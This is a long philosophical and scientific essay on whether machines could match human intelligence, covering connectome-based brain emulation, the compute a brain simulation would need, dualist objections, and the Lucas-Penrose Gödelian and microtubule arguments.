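| Fruit fly | About 166,700 | All | Predict responses involved in feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | About 70 million | About 0.2% of the brain | Reproduce pieces of cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion | About 0.00007% of the brain | Test hardware with very simple neurons |

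The worm is the most awkward case for those who think machine intelligence is possible. Researchers published its wiring diagram in 1986, after fifteen years of tracing neurons by hand. Forty years later, nobody has emulated the worm. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has simulated basic crawling. BAAIWorm, from 2024, models 136 of the worm's neurons and 96 muscles, and its simulated worm zigzags toward a chemical as a real one does.

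A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly or with what effect. When experimenters activated neurons in the worm's head and measured the responses across 23,433 pairs, the signals often didn't follow the diagram, because chemicals also carry messages outside the connections it shows. Nobody has recorded more than about half of the worm's neurons at once. Neural networks trained on recordings from 284 worms could predict a worm's brain activity for up to about 20 seconds. If the present trend held, predicting roughly two minutes would require recordings from some 8,400 worms. The main problem seems to be missing data, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. The worm is therefore weak evidence that emulation is impossible, though it is good evidence against the view that a wiring diagram is nearly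 enough.

Work on flies has moved faster. A map of a female fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons (Live Science, *New map of a male fly central nervous system*, 2026), appeared in 2024. The same year, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues turned such a map into a working model (*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, 2024). The model was simple, as Mineault explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026). Each model neuron adds up its inputs, which slowly leak away, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. Every neuron has the same settings, and the strength of each connection comes from the map, multiplied by one number that Shiu and colleagues found by trial and error. Even so, when they switched on the neurons that sense sugar, the model correctly predicted neurons that a real fly needs to begin feeding.

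It is remarkable that such a crude copy works at all. But a 2026 review, *Connectomes*, describes such a model as a twin of the wiring, not of the living brain. Its builders have to guess from other evidence whether a connection excites or inhibits, and they assume that more contacts between two neurons mean a stronger effect. According to the review, such models can make predictions about groups of neurons but not about single ones.

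In 2026 researchers added the nerve cord, the fly's version of a spinal cord. In June a team led from Harvard and Princeton published a map of the brain and cord together, with about 160,000 neurons according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly*. A map of a male fly followed on September 3, with 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types. It took the equivalent of 44 years of human labor, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026).

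Claims about these maps have gone beyond the evidence. The startup Eon Systems announced that it had connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* notes that the brain model rests on the work of Shiu and colleagues, and that Eon had not released the new part, the link to the body. In September people posted videos of virtual flies playing video games. Mineault found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could inspect did not really use the fly's wiring to turn sensation into movement. One developer, whose virtual fly plays the rhythm game Beat Saber, admitted that it had overlearned a single track and made little use of what it saw.

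*The digital sphinx* (Tuthill, 2026) shows how easily such a demonstration can mislead. Tuthill and three colleagues connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body, and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements. The virtual fly walked much like a real one, although worms have no legs. Lifelike behavior is therefore poor evidence that a model copies an animal faithfully. But the experiment is mildly encouraging about AGI, because it shows that training can produce a behavior without copying the process that normally produces it.

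Mammals are much further off. The largest piece of human brain mapped in this detail is about a cubic millimeter, and researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Images of a whole human brain would fill at least 2 zettabytes, or two billion one-terabyte disks. But the cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 for young zebrafish. At that price, a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion, though mammals' larger neurons are harder to trace.

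Neuroscientists expect brain emulation to take a long time. In a survey reported in *What are memories made of?* (2025), the median respondent gave a 50% chance of emulating a worm's brain by 2045, a mouse's by 2065 and a human's by 2125. Respondents could answer "never", but at least half were 90% confident that a human brain would be emulated by 2200.

### How much computing does a brain do?

The computing power needed to simulate a brain depends on how much of the brain's detail matters. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a fairly simple model of a mouse neuron needs between 0.3 and 4 million arithmetical operations a second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. For the whole mouse brain, this comes to around 10¹⁴ operations a second and 1 to 2 terabytes. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra AI chip is fast enough but has only 288 gigabytes of memory, so the model would need four to seven chips.

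If emulating a human neuron takes no more computation or memory than emulating a mouse neuron, the same figures imply that a human brain would need between 3 × 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second and 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes of memory. The fastest supercomputers already exceed 10¹⁸ operations a second. Between 4,500 and 9,000 Blackwell Ultra chips would provide enough memory, and the largest AI data centers have far more chips than that. Moving data between the chips fast enough would be harder, and human neurons may need more than mouse neurons, but it seems we could build a computer able to run an emulation at this level of detail.

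Emulating a brain in ever finer detail would soon take too much computing power. Landgrebe and Smith count roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles in a brain. A computer that updated 10¹⁸ of them a second would take about three years to update each particle once. Nobody yet knows which details an emulation needs between the coarsest level and individual particles, and Zanichelli and colleagues think only experiments on small animals will settle it.

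The brain runs on about 20 watts and fits inside a skull, so at least one form of general intelligence doesn't require vast resources. A digital computer might still need more than a brain does. But anyone who thinks its requirements must be astronomical needs to explain what the brain does on 20 watts that no machine could do with the resources available to us.

### Date, method, cost and consciousness

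Someone can accept the whole argument and still expect a long wait. In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100. He thought the main bottleneck was finding the right algorithms, and that nobody had come close to finding them. He also conceded that every route to AI had proved surprisingly hard.

The argument also does not favor one route to machine intelligence. Chalmers doubted that anyone would write an AGI's program directly, but he left open emulation, artificial evolution and machine learning. The argument is therefore hard to refute by showing that one method fails. Even if nobody could ever emulate a brain, a trained network might still perform as well as one.

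An AGI could also cost more than anyone would want to pay. A machine that did a lawyer's work for a million dollars an hour would be an AGI, but few people would hire it.

The five premises concern only what the machine can do, not whether it would be conscious. Chalmers believes that a system that duplicated the brain's internal computations as well as its behavior would also have understanding and consciousness. Searle would deny this, but he could do so without rejecting any of the premises.

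## Would an immaterial mind rule it out?

Dualists think that the mind, or some part of it, is not physical, so they reject the premise that a physical process produces human intelligence. Many of them conclude that no machine could equal a person. Whether this follows depends on what they think the mind does to the body.

### Minds that act and minds that only accompany

Interactionists think that mind and body affect each other. On their view, if you drop a brick on your foot, the injury causes pain in your mind, and the pain makes you hop. Epiphenomenalists think that the brain causes both the pain and the hopping, and that the pain has no effects. The biologist T. H. Huxley compared consciousness to a locomotive's steam whistle, which sounds while the engine works but doesn't help to turn the wheels.

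If Huxley was right, Shakespeare's brain would have moved his pen in just the same way without any consciousness. A machine therefore wouldn't need consciousness to write the sonnets. Epiphenomenalists can deny that a machine would enjoy its poems, but their view gives them no reason to think it couldn't write them.

Only interactionism could limit performance, and it conflicts with the causal closure of physics, the principle that every physical event that has a cause has physical causes sufficient to produce it, or at least to fix its probability. If an immaterial mind makes a difference to what someone's hand writes, closure is false. Some neuron in the brain must fire when physics predicts that it won't, or the reverse.

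Interactionists can't avoid this by appealing to quantum chance. Suppose some event at a nerve ending has a 50% chance of happening each time under physical law, and the mind raises it to 60%. No single event would break a law. But over a thousand occasions there would be about 600 such events instead of 500, and a gap that large would almost never arise by luck. So interactionists are still committed to a prediction about neurons that experimenters could in principle test.

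Nobody has found such a departure. Physiologists explain the firing of nerve cells by the movement of charged atoms across a membrane, and in the cells they have studied, this explanation doesn't seem to need a mind. The evidence has gaps, since nobody can record every neuron in a worm, let alone in a person. Experiments on worms also wouldn't count against René Descartes's view, because he thought that animals were machines and only people had minds. Closure is a well-supported generalization from the rest of nature, but interactionists think human brains are an exception.

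Even if interactionists are right, a machine might get the same results by other means, so those who deny AGI have to say which results need a mind.

### Descartes's two tests

In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), Descartes imagined machines that looked and moved like people, and gave two ways to tell them from real people. One was conversation. He could imagine a machine that asked what you wanted if you touched it in one place and cried out in pain if you touched it in another, but he could not imagine one that gave a sensible answer to whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest people can.

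The other was generality. A machine might do some things better than we do, but it would fail at others, which would show that it did not act from understanding. Descartes called reason a "universal instrument" that can be used in every situation, but he thought a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each action. He considered it "morally impossible" for one machine to contain enough arrangements for every situation in life. He meant impossible in practice, so he wasn't claiming to have a proof.

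This barrier is specific enough to yield predictions. The one about conversation held for more than three centuries. ELIZA, with its stock replies, was not much better than the machine that cries out when touched. Today's chatbots, however, can answer almost anything sensibly. *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets* (2026), from a robotics group at Brown University, argues that something profound is still missing from language models, but grants that they have passed Turing's test "by many measures". That test demands more than Descartes's, since the machine must also pass for human.

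Descartes's prediction about generality has held up better. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) describes AI as likely to combine superhuman abilities in some areas with subhuman ones in others, which is close to the pattern he predicted. But he explained the pattern by assuming that every new ability would need its own machinery, and this turned out to be wrong. A universal computer needs only a new program, and a language model uses one set of weights to write French, explain a contract and correct computer code. Its remaining weaknesses may be serious, but Descartes's reasoning no longer gives us grounds to think they are permanent.

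### Does a calculator add?

James Ross, an American philosopher, devised a newer argument for an immaterial intellect. Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, starts from arithmetic and logic instead of consciousness. Feser (2013), in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, defends the argument at length and gives its basic structure:

1. All formal thinking, such as adding, is determinate.
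2. No physical process is determinate.
3. So no formal thinking is a physical process.

A process is determinate, in this sense, if it is one definite operation and not equally some other operation that is incompatible with it.

The second premise relies on a puzzle from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You say 125. A skeptic replies that by "plus" you have always meant "quus", which works like this:

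*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if *x* and *y* are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise

All your past answers fit quus as well as they fit plus, so perhaps you should have said 5. Recalling that you told yourself "I mean plus" doesn't help, because the skeptic will ask what you meant by "plus". If you have added larger numbers before, the skeptic can replace 57 with a number bigger than any you have used.

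Ross applies this to machines. Everything a calculator has displayed fits addition, but it also fits countless other functions that differ from addition only in cases the calculator hasn't reached. One of his examples is a function that gives the ordinary sum for the first 10⁴⁰ years and a number one too large after that. Feser, following Kripke, argues that opening the calculator won't show which function it computes. If it displayed 5 for 68 + 57, it would be broken only if it was supposed to add, and that depends on what its designer intended. Ross concludes that the calculator doesn't compute any of these functions and only "adds the way puppets walk".

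Someone might reply that people don't really add either, but only come close. Ross thinks that saying this would have enormous consequences. A form of reasoning that is only nearly valid will sometimes lead from truths to a falsehood, so if we never reason in exactly valid forms, nobody has ever proved anything. And to deny that we add, we need a definite idea of what adding is, which is already a determinate thought.

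Peter Dillard, a critic of Ross, objects that circuits differ physically in what they compute, since an AND gate is not an OR gate. Feser answers that which gate a circuit is also depends on the designer, and he has a point. Take a circuit whose output voltage is high only when both inputs are high. If high voltage stands for "true", it is an AND gate. If low voltage stands for "true", the output is false only when both inputs are false, so the same circuit is an OR gate.

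Ross is less convincing about why people escape the puzzle. He says that someone who makes mistakes, or can't keep a long sum in mind, may still be adding, because those limits are accidental, but he makes no such allowance for calculators. The supposed difference is that a person grasps what addition is, but Kripke thought his puzzle applied to minds too, since no memory, mental image or feeling rules out quus. Feser answers that a concept, unlike a word or a picture, has no nature apart from its meaning, so it could not have meant something else. Kripke had called this sort of answer "desperate" because it leaves the state of meaning addition completely mysterious. Feser replies that a mystery is better than an incoherent theory. Perhaps it is, but a physicalist may then ask why we should accept a mysterious immaterial state rather than a mysterious physical one.

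### Correct answers without addition

Even if Ross is right about all this, the calculator still displays 125 when someone enters 68 + 57, and that is the correct answer. Ross agrees, and says that machines get our results "perhaps even more reliably than we do". A calculator that followed his 10⁴⁰-year function would not make a mistake in the lifetime of the universe. His argument depends on a difference between adding and simulating addition that need never appear in any actual answer, so it cannot also show that machines will give wrong answers.

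A machine that merely simulated logic could also do harder work, such as printing a proof that mathematicians could check line by line. Ross says what machines lack and why thinking needs it, but he names no task at which they must fail.

A defender could add that the immaterial part of thought changes what people write down. Feser (2017) describes a human being as one substance with both bodily and non-bodily operations, rather than as Descartes's separate mind moving a body. He accepts that thinking normally needs the brain, and isn't surprised that brain damage impairs it. In his defense of Ross, he suggests that the activity of neurons may be the matter of a thought and the activity of the intellect its form, as bronze is the matter of a statue and its shape the form. But if neurons do what physics predicts, a machine that copied them closely enough would write the same proofs. If they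 don't, Feser needs the same unobserved departures from physics as Descartes.

In a book review quoted by Mind Matters (2019), Feser also reports an argument by the economist Gary Smith that because computers lack concepts, a computer scanning a story about betrayal will miss the theme if the word "betrayal" does not appear. This was a fair criticism of programs that looked for keywords. Today's chatbots usually identify such a theme, as readers can check by writing a new story. Either these systems have the concept of betrayal, or a machine can identify the theme without it.

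### What religious writers deny

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence, says that AI produces texts and pictures with a speed and skill that often match or exceed ours. It introduces AGI as something many researchers hope to build, and doesn't object that they can't. Its denials concern understanding, experience and status. It says that AI lacks "the ability to think", that no AI can genuinely feel empathy, and that AI is not a person.

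A few passages come closer to setting a limit on AI's performance. The Vatican says that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment, which allows that it might later. It also says that no device working only with data can match what people learn from an illness or a sunset, but this concerns what an experience is worth to the person who has it. The Vatican has a good reason not to rest its case on performance, because if human worth depended on abilities, an unconscious person would lose it. It bases human dignity instead on our being made in the image of God, and the arrival of AGI would not contradict that doctrine.

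Pope Leo XIV has since written an encyclical on AI, signed in May 2026 on the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's letter on the condition of workers. The notice of the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) gives the encyclical's theme as safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. People may need safeguarding whatever machines can do. Catholic Insight's *What Have We Even Been Doing This Whole Time?* (2026) asks whether an imitation of human intelligence could become so good that it would be the same sort of thing as a person. A perfect imitation would perform as well as we do either way, so this too is a question about what a machine is rather than what it can do.

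Two other writers do deny that machines will match human performance. Sammons (2026), in *No, Artificial General Intelligence is Not Coming*, an article in the Catholic magazine Crisis, first defines AGI as the ability to do any cognitive task that an educated person can. He then raises the standard to matching the smartest human in every field, which no human does. He compares AI to the world's best dribbler of a basketball, who can't shoot, pass, defend or even run with the ball. Yet he reports that AI has refuted a famous mathematical conjecture and helped him repair his car, which suggests that it has more than one skill. Even if the comparison is fair to present systems, it doesn't show that AI can't gain the skills it lacks. Sammons also says that AI experts don't understand human intelligence and that many of them are socially awkward, but people can succeed in building something without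 a theory of it or good social skills.

Dembski, in *Artificial General Intelligence as an Idol for Destruction*, goes further and calls AGI "inherently unattainable". He holds that the mind is not a mechanical device and that AI will never match the full range of human functioning, a separate matter from whether it could have an inner life. He concedes that AGI, unlike faster-than-light travel, can't be dismissed just by citing physics. Much of his essay is about idolatry, which he thinks demeans people by reducing them to machines. That may be a reason to dislike the belief in AGI, but Dembski says an idol's power comes from faith that it is attainable, whether or not it is.

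Dembski also denies that a creation can exceed its creator in its "order of being". He says that Blaise Pascal's calculating machine may have been better than Pascal at some arithmetic, but nobody would rank it above Pascal. This is surely right. But a machine could outperform its maker at every task and still not rank above him, so the ranking gives no support to Dembski's denial that a machine could perform that well.

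### Could a machine be given a soul?

Turing answered the theological objection by saying that God could give a soul to a machine. Whether this makes sense depends on what a soul is. If it is a separate thing joined to a body, as Descartes thought, it is hard to see why God could join it to flesh but not to silicon. The Vatican instead teaches that soul and body form a single nature, and Feser adds that a computer, unlike a living thing, gets its functions from outside. On their view, God could not give a soul to a finished computer without turning it into a new kind of creature.

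Engineers building a thinking machine would not have to make its soul themselves. The Catholic Church teaches that God creates each human soul directly, so parents don't make their children's souls either. But long experience gives parents reason to expect that their children will think, and engineers would have no similar reason to expect God to give a machine a soul.

To rule out AGI, then, a dualist has to claim both that human performance needs a soul and that God will never give one to a machine. This view meets all four conditions for ruling AGI out: it is consistent, it allows for human intelligence, it excludes machine performance, and AGI would refute it, as long as its holders don't then decide that the machine received a soul after all. But it lacks evidence. Nobody has found neurons that disobey physics, and unless chatbots already have souls, conversation and other tasks that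 were supposed to need an immaterial mind have turned out not to need one.

### Gold and fool's gold

Defenders can reply that good performance does not establish intelligence. Feser (2026) imagines a miner who defines gold as "a yellow metal" and announces that he has found some. Pyrite, or fool's gold, would meet that definition too. Feser argues that a definition of intelligence must likewise separate real intelligence from mimicry before anyone can say that a machine is intelligent. In an earlier essay, quoted by Mind Matters (2019), he says that apart from its designers' intentions, the currents in a computer mean no more than those in a toaster, and that the intelligence belongs to the people who build and use the computer.

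This is a fair reply to anyone who infers understanding from performance alone. But pyrite is a poor comparison for a machine that performs as well as we do, because it doesn't behave like gold. It is much less dense, and it leaves a dark streak on a porcelain tile where gold leaves a yellow one. If machine intelligence is fool's gold, there should be a task that exposes the difference, and Ross's argument doesn't include one.

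The best candidate is probably a task with no human examples to copy. A defender could say that machines' apparent understanding comes from the people whose words they learn from, so machines will fail where nobody has yet done the thinking. The refuted conjecture that Sammons mentions is awkward for this view, since the mathematicians had not found the answer themselves. A defender might answer that refuting a conjecture takes only one counterexample, which a machine might find by searching, whereas founding a new branch of mathematics takes a new idea. The defender would then at least be making a prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

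## Would a mind that no computer can simulate rule it out?

A mind could be wholly physical and still be impossible for any computer to simulate. If people can reliably answer questions that no step-by-step procedure can answer, then something in the brain is not computable, and no program will match it. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, claimed that a theorem of mathematical logic reveals such a difference between minds and machines. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), and concluded that physics must contain something no computer can simulate.

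### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms, or starting assumptions, and rules for deriving further statements from them, all exact enough that a computer could check any proof. Peano arithmetic, for example, has axioms about adding and multiplying whole numbers. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if it proves only true statements.

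In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved his first incompleteness theorem: if a formal system F is consistent and contains enough arithmetic, there is a true statement of arithmetic that F cannot prove. He gave every formula and every proof a code number, which turns claims about proofs in F into claims about whole numbers. He could then construct a formula that amounts to "F cannot prove this sentence". This formula is called the Gödel sentence of F, written G(F).

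Suppose F could prove G(F). Checking a proof is mechanical, so F could also prove that G(F) is provable. But that is the negation of G(F), and F would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it cannot prove G(F), and since that is what G(F) means, G(F) is true.

F can itself prove that if F is consistent, then G(F) is true. If F could also prove that it is consistent, it could prove G(F), which it cannot do if it is consistent. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Anyone who claims to see that G(F) is true therefore has to know that F is consistent.

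Consistency doesn't guarantee truth, either. In *Penrose's Gödelian argument*, Feferman gives the example of adding to Peano arithmetic the axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, so is the new system, but the added axiom is false.

Penrose prefers a version of the theorem that comes from Turing. It concerns a program that examines computations and halts only when it has established that the one it is examining will run forever. By numbering the computations, we can find one that consists of the program examining that same computation. If the program halted, the computation would halt too, and the program would be wrong. So if the program never makes a mistake, this computation runs forever and the program can never establish that it does.

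### Lucas's game

Lucas argues that a machine has finitely many parts, so it has finitely many kinds of operation, and we could write them down as the rules of a formal system. That system can prove whatever the machine can produce as true. The system has a Gödel sentence, which the machine can't produce as true but which we "can see to be true". So, he concludes, the machine isn't an adequate model of the mind.

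An obvious reply is to give the machine its Gödel sentence as an extra axiom, but that makes a different machine, which has a new Gödel sentence. Lucas treats the dispute as a game in which his opponent first names a definite machine. A machine that automatically adds Gödel sentences without end is still a definite machine, so it has a Gödel sentence too.

Lucas concedes that we could build a machine to imitate any given piece of mental behavior, but he thinks no single machine could imitate every piece, just as there is a number larger than any given number but none larger than all of them. He also concedes that machines might surpass us in nearly everything, and that the question they fail is rather trivial. He wanted to show that minds and machines are different, and a trivial difference is enough for that. Strictly speaking, it would also rule out AGI on a computer, since AGI has to be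 able to learn every intellectual task that people can do. But few people who hope for AGI, or fear it, would care much if a machine failed only at this question.

### Can we see that the system is sound?

Penrose applies the argument to human mathematical insight as a whole, not to one person's:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all human mathematical insight.
2. We can see that F is sound.
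3. So we can see that its Gödel sentence is true.
4. F cannot prove its Gödel sentence.
5. So F did not capture all human mathematical insight.

Nearly all the problems with Penrose's argument lie in the claim that we can see that F is sound. Penrose shows only that if a program captures our insight, we can't know that the program is sound. The philosopher Hilary Putnam (1995), in a review of *Shadows of the Mind*, and Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, both accept this but deny that it is a problem for AI.

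Putnam asks us to imagine the program for a mathematician's brain printed in a book the size of the New York telephone directory. The program might generate only rules of proof that we can justify one at a time, yet be so tangled that nobody could tell it does this. Programmers already have this problem with code that others have patched for years.

Penrose thinks we could see that F is sound by checking its parts. We would recognize each axiom as true, and we would hardly rely on rules of inference that looked dubious to us. Chalmers replies that a simulation of a brain doesn't come with axioms and rules. Logicians can convert any program that produces theorems into a system with axioms and rules, but the resulting rules may be as complicated as the program.

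Perhaps neuroscientists could discover that F is the program our brains run, and we could then infer that F is sound because we are. Chalmers answers that this inference would use outside evidence, such as brain scans. Gödel's theorem limits what F can prove from its own resources, but it doesn't stop F from learning about itself from the same evidence.

Penrose (1996), in a reply to his critics, admits that a sound program we could never recognize as sound is logically possible. He finds it far-fetched, and his best reason is evolutionary. Mathematicians can establish truths that go beyond the standard axioms for infinite sets. Our remote ancestors had no use for such truths, so natural selection can hardly have given them a special program for finding them. Penrose suggests that it favored a general capacity to understand, which he thinks is not computable. But whether or not it was computable,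 a general capacity to reason could have helped our ancestors track animals and settle quarrels, and much later led to set theory. The evolutionary argument therefore supports a general capacity, but Penrose needs a separate argument to show that this capacity is not computable.

Gödel was more cautious than either of his followers. In a 1951 lecture he concluded that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or some problems about whole-number solutions to equations are absolutely unsolvable. Lucas believes that Gödel privately rejected the second possibility. If so, Gödel had a reason beyond the theorem, which leaves both possibilities open.

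### Are we consistent?

An inconsistent formal system can prove anything, including its own Gödel sentence, so Gödel's theorem does not limit what it can prove. Putnam suggested to Lucas in conversation that people might be inconsistent machines. Lucas replied that such a machine would affirm anything, whereas people contradict themselves by mistake and drop a contradiction once they notice it.

Some of the mistakes last a long time. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colors are enough for any map until Percy Heawood found the error in 1890. The computer scientist Drew McDermott used this example against Penrose, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*. Penrose answers that mathematicians can correct such errors, and that he is concerned with what they can see in principle.

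The first of two difficulties with this answer is that a program simulating people who correct themselves must also be able to withdraw its assertions, and Putnam points out that Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to such programs. Lucas had argued that any definite rule for revising axioms just gives us another formal system. But the theorem is about statements that a system proves once and for all. If a program can withdraw statements, there may be no procedure for listing the ones it will never withdraw, and then those don't form a formal system.

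The other difficulty is that AGI only has to match real people, not an idealized mathematician who never dies and corrects every error. Penrose anticipates this objection, and asks how real mathematicians could get ever closer to a non-computable ideal if they were computers themselves. But a computer can approach a non-computable ideal. It can run every program for longer and longer and list those that have halted. The list gets closer to a complete list of the programs that halt, although no computer can decide in general which programs belong on it.

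### A sentence that Lucas cannot assert

Whiteley (1962), in *Minds, Machines and Godel*, thought Lucas's argument looked like "a kind of logical conjuring-trick", and did not claim that the mind is a machine. He is best known for a trick of his own:

Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence.

Suppose that Lucas asserts the sentence and remains consistent. Then he has done what it says he cannot do, so it is false, as he can easily see. To stay consistent he must therefore not assert it, and that makes it true. Anyone except Lucas can consistently say so, including Whiteley, Lucas's students and a talking computer.

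The sentence was written about Lucas, and we could write one about Whiteley just as easily, so nobody would infer from it that Lucas has a different kind of mind from his students or that the computer has an insight he lacks. A Gödel sentence is similarly constructed for one system, and other systems can often prove it.

Penrose objects that sentences like Whiteley's resemble "This sentence is false", whereas a Gödel sentence is an ordinary, if very long, statement about whole numbers. He is right about the difference, so Whiteley's sentence doesn't refute Lucas by itself. But it does show that someone who can't assert a truth that everyone else can assert isn't necessarily inferior or of another kind.

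### "Suppose I am F"

Penrose has another argument, which nobody can answer by saying that F is too complicated to understand. Chalmers considers it the more interesting of the two and remarks that most commentators missed it. In outline:

1. Suppose that I am F, meaning that F captures all my mathematical reasoning.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound, so on this supposition F is sound. So is F′, which is F with the extra assumption "I am F".
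3. It follows that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. I have just worked this out by reasoning from the assumption that I am F, which is exactly what F′ can do.
5. But F′ cannot prove its own Gödel sentence.
6. So I am not F, whatever system F may be.

Here I don't need to examine F. I need only be certain that my own reasoning is sound, and Chalmers argues, using an idea from Daryl McCullough, that this certainty leads to a contradiction whether or not I am a computer. He imagines a thinker who is certain of her own consistency and considers a sentence S, which means "I do not believe S". She reasons: "If I believed S, I would notice that I believed it. I would also believe that I don't believe it, because that is what S means. I would then be inconsistent, and I know I'm not. So I don't believe S, which means that S is true." She now believes S, and has contradicted herself. Chalmers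 concludes that Penrose blames the wrong assumption, and that we should instead give up the certainty that we are sound.

Penrose replies that we need only consider claims that a particular computation will never halt. He describes an imaginary being that answers every question of this kind correctly and says nothing else. It can trust its own answers without paradox, because "I do not believe S" isn't a claim about a computation. The being is not a computer, since no computer could answer all those questions.

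This is a good reply to Chalmers's paradox, but it doesn't save the argument. If the thinker is a computer, "I will never prove this" becomes a claim that a particular computation, a search through everything she can prove, never halts, and the contradiction returns. So a computer can't be certain of its own soundness even about halting, while Penrose's imaginary being can. To show that we resemble the being and not the computer, Penrose would have to show that we are entitled to that certainty.

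He says that science would collapse without it, since science depends on mathematics. But Feferman reports that all the mathematics scientists use can apparently be carried out in a system that logicians can reduce to Peano arithmetic. We can be very confident of that mathematics and still doubt whether everything people could in principle accept as proved is true. Gottlob Frege was confident of his theory of sets until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it.

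Feferman finds a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, and he thinks Penrose's technical slips don't by themselves undermine the case against it. But he doesn't believe that Gödel's theorem helps to make that case. He says mathematicians find proofs by insight and guesswork, not by searching through all possible proofs until they reach the right one. That is true, but a computer doesn't have to search that way either.

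### Quantum events in microtubules

Standard quantum theory can't supply the non-computable process that Penrose needs, because an ordinary computer with enough time can calculate its predictions as accurately as we like. A quantum system can be in a superposition, a combination of two or more states, but we only ever observe one of them, and physicists disagree about how that one is selected. Penrose looks for his non-computable process there. He thinks that gravity makes superpositions unstable, and that a future theory of how they collapse into one state will not be computable.

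He and the anesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff locate these events in microtubules, tiny hollow cylinders inside cells, built from the protein tubulin. Tubulin molecules can change shape, and the two propose that large numbers of them, across at least thousands of neurons, enter a superposition of different shapes together. When the superposed arrangements differ enough in where their mass lies, the superposition collapses into one of them. Penrose places the non-computable element in which arrangement results, rather than in when the collapse happens. On their account, the result then changes the strength of many connections between neurons at once.

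In 1996 Penrose acknowledged that the physical theory had "yet to be discovered", that his reasons for expecting it to be non-computable were far from conclusive, and that nobody had directly observed the right kind of activity in microtubules. Other cells have microtubules too, so people asked him why the liver isn't conscious. He answered that microtubules in neurons are more stable and lie parallel to one another.

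The most influential objection is that the brain is too warm and wet for such superpositions to last. A superposition disappears, for practical purposes, when its surroundings carry away information about which state the system is in, a process called decoherence. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane. A neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing would have those ions on both sides of the membrane at once, about 10 nanometers apart, and a single collision with a water molecule is enough to carry away information about where an ion is. In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, Tegmark (1999) calculated that superpositions in neurons and microtubules last between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹³ seconds. The brain processes that matter for thinking take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second, which is at least ten billion times longer.

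Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszynski replied in 2002 that Tegmark had calculated the figure for a model that nobody held. For the superpositions Hameroff and Penrose propose, whose parts are much closer together, they calculated 10 to 100 microseconds. They suggested that ordered water and a surrounding gel might shield microtubules well enough to extend this to a tenth of a second. They also objected that Tegmark's formula makes superpositions last longer as the temperature rises. *Quantum Models of Mind* (2004) found a mistake about temperature in this objection. The physicist Henry Stapp avoids the dispute in *Decoherence, Quantum Zeno Effect, and the Efficacy of Mental Effort*, because he designed his own quantum theory of mind to work even if decoherence is rapid.

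Experimenters have since tested parts of the proposal. In 2020 physicists at the Gran Sasso underground laboratory in Italy reported that they had looked for the faint radiation that the simplest version of gravity-driven collapse should produce, and had found too little of it. This counts against that version but not against every other. In 2024 a team at Wellesley College gave rats a drug that stabilizes microtubules, and they took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under an anesthetic gas. The same year another group reported that light-absorbing molecules in microtubules emit light collectively at room temperature, which is a quantum effect.

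The result with the rats is some evidence that microtubules play a part in anesthesia, but they could do so by ordinary chemistry. The collective light is better evidence that quantum effects can occur in them. Neither experiment bears on whether the brain does something non-computable, which is the claim that matters most here. A quantum computer also keeps superpositions going, and it can't compute anything that an ordinary computer couldn't compute eventually, so even superpositions that lasted for an hour in microtubules would give us no reason to think that the brain does something non-computable.

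Penrose accepts that nobody could observe non-computability directly. He compares it to determinism, which physicists attributed to the planets because Newton's theory is deterministic and had passed its other tests. To show that collapse is non-computable, we would first need a successful theory of it, and then a proof that no computer can simulate it.

### Machines that are not computers

Even if brains depend on non-computable physics, engineers might build devices that use it too, as Chalmers says in defending his emulation argument. McCarthy (1995), in *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs*, reads Penrose as arguing that nobody can construct an artificial mind "without new physics", which does not rule out constructing one with it. If microtubules matter, engineers might even grow them. The view would rule out AGI on any digital computer, including a digital emulation of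 a brain, but not AGI in artifacts that use the same physics as the brain.

Lucas, whose mathematical argument against mechanical minds is the best known, says something similar about it. He allows that people might one day build an artificial mind, but he would not call it a machine. If we built a sufficiently complicated system of valves and relays, he says, it might stop being predictable and begin to have a mind of its own. If it could also answer the Gödel question, he would say that it was no longer "a machine within the meaning of the act", and that we had created a mind, much as parents do.

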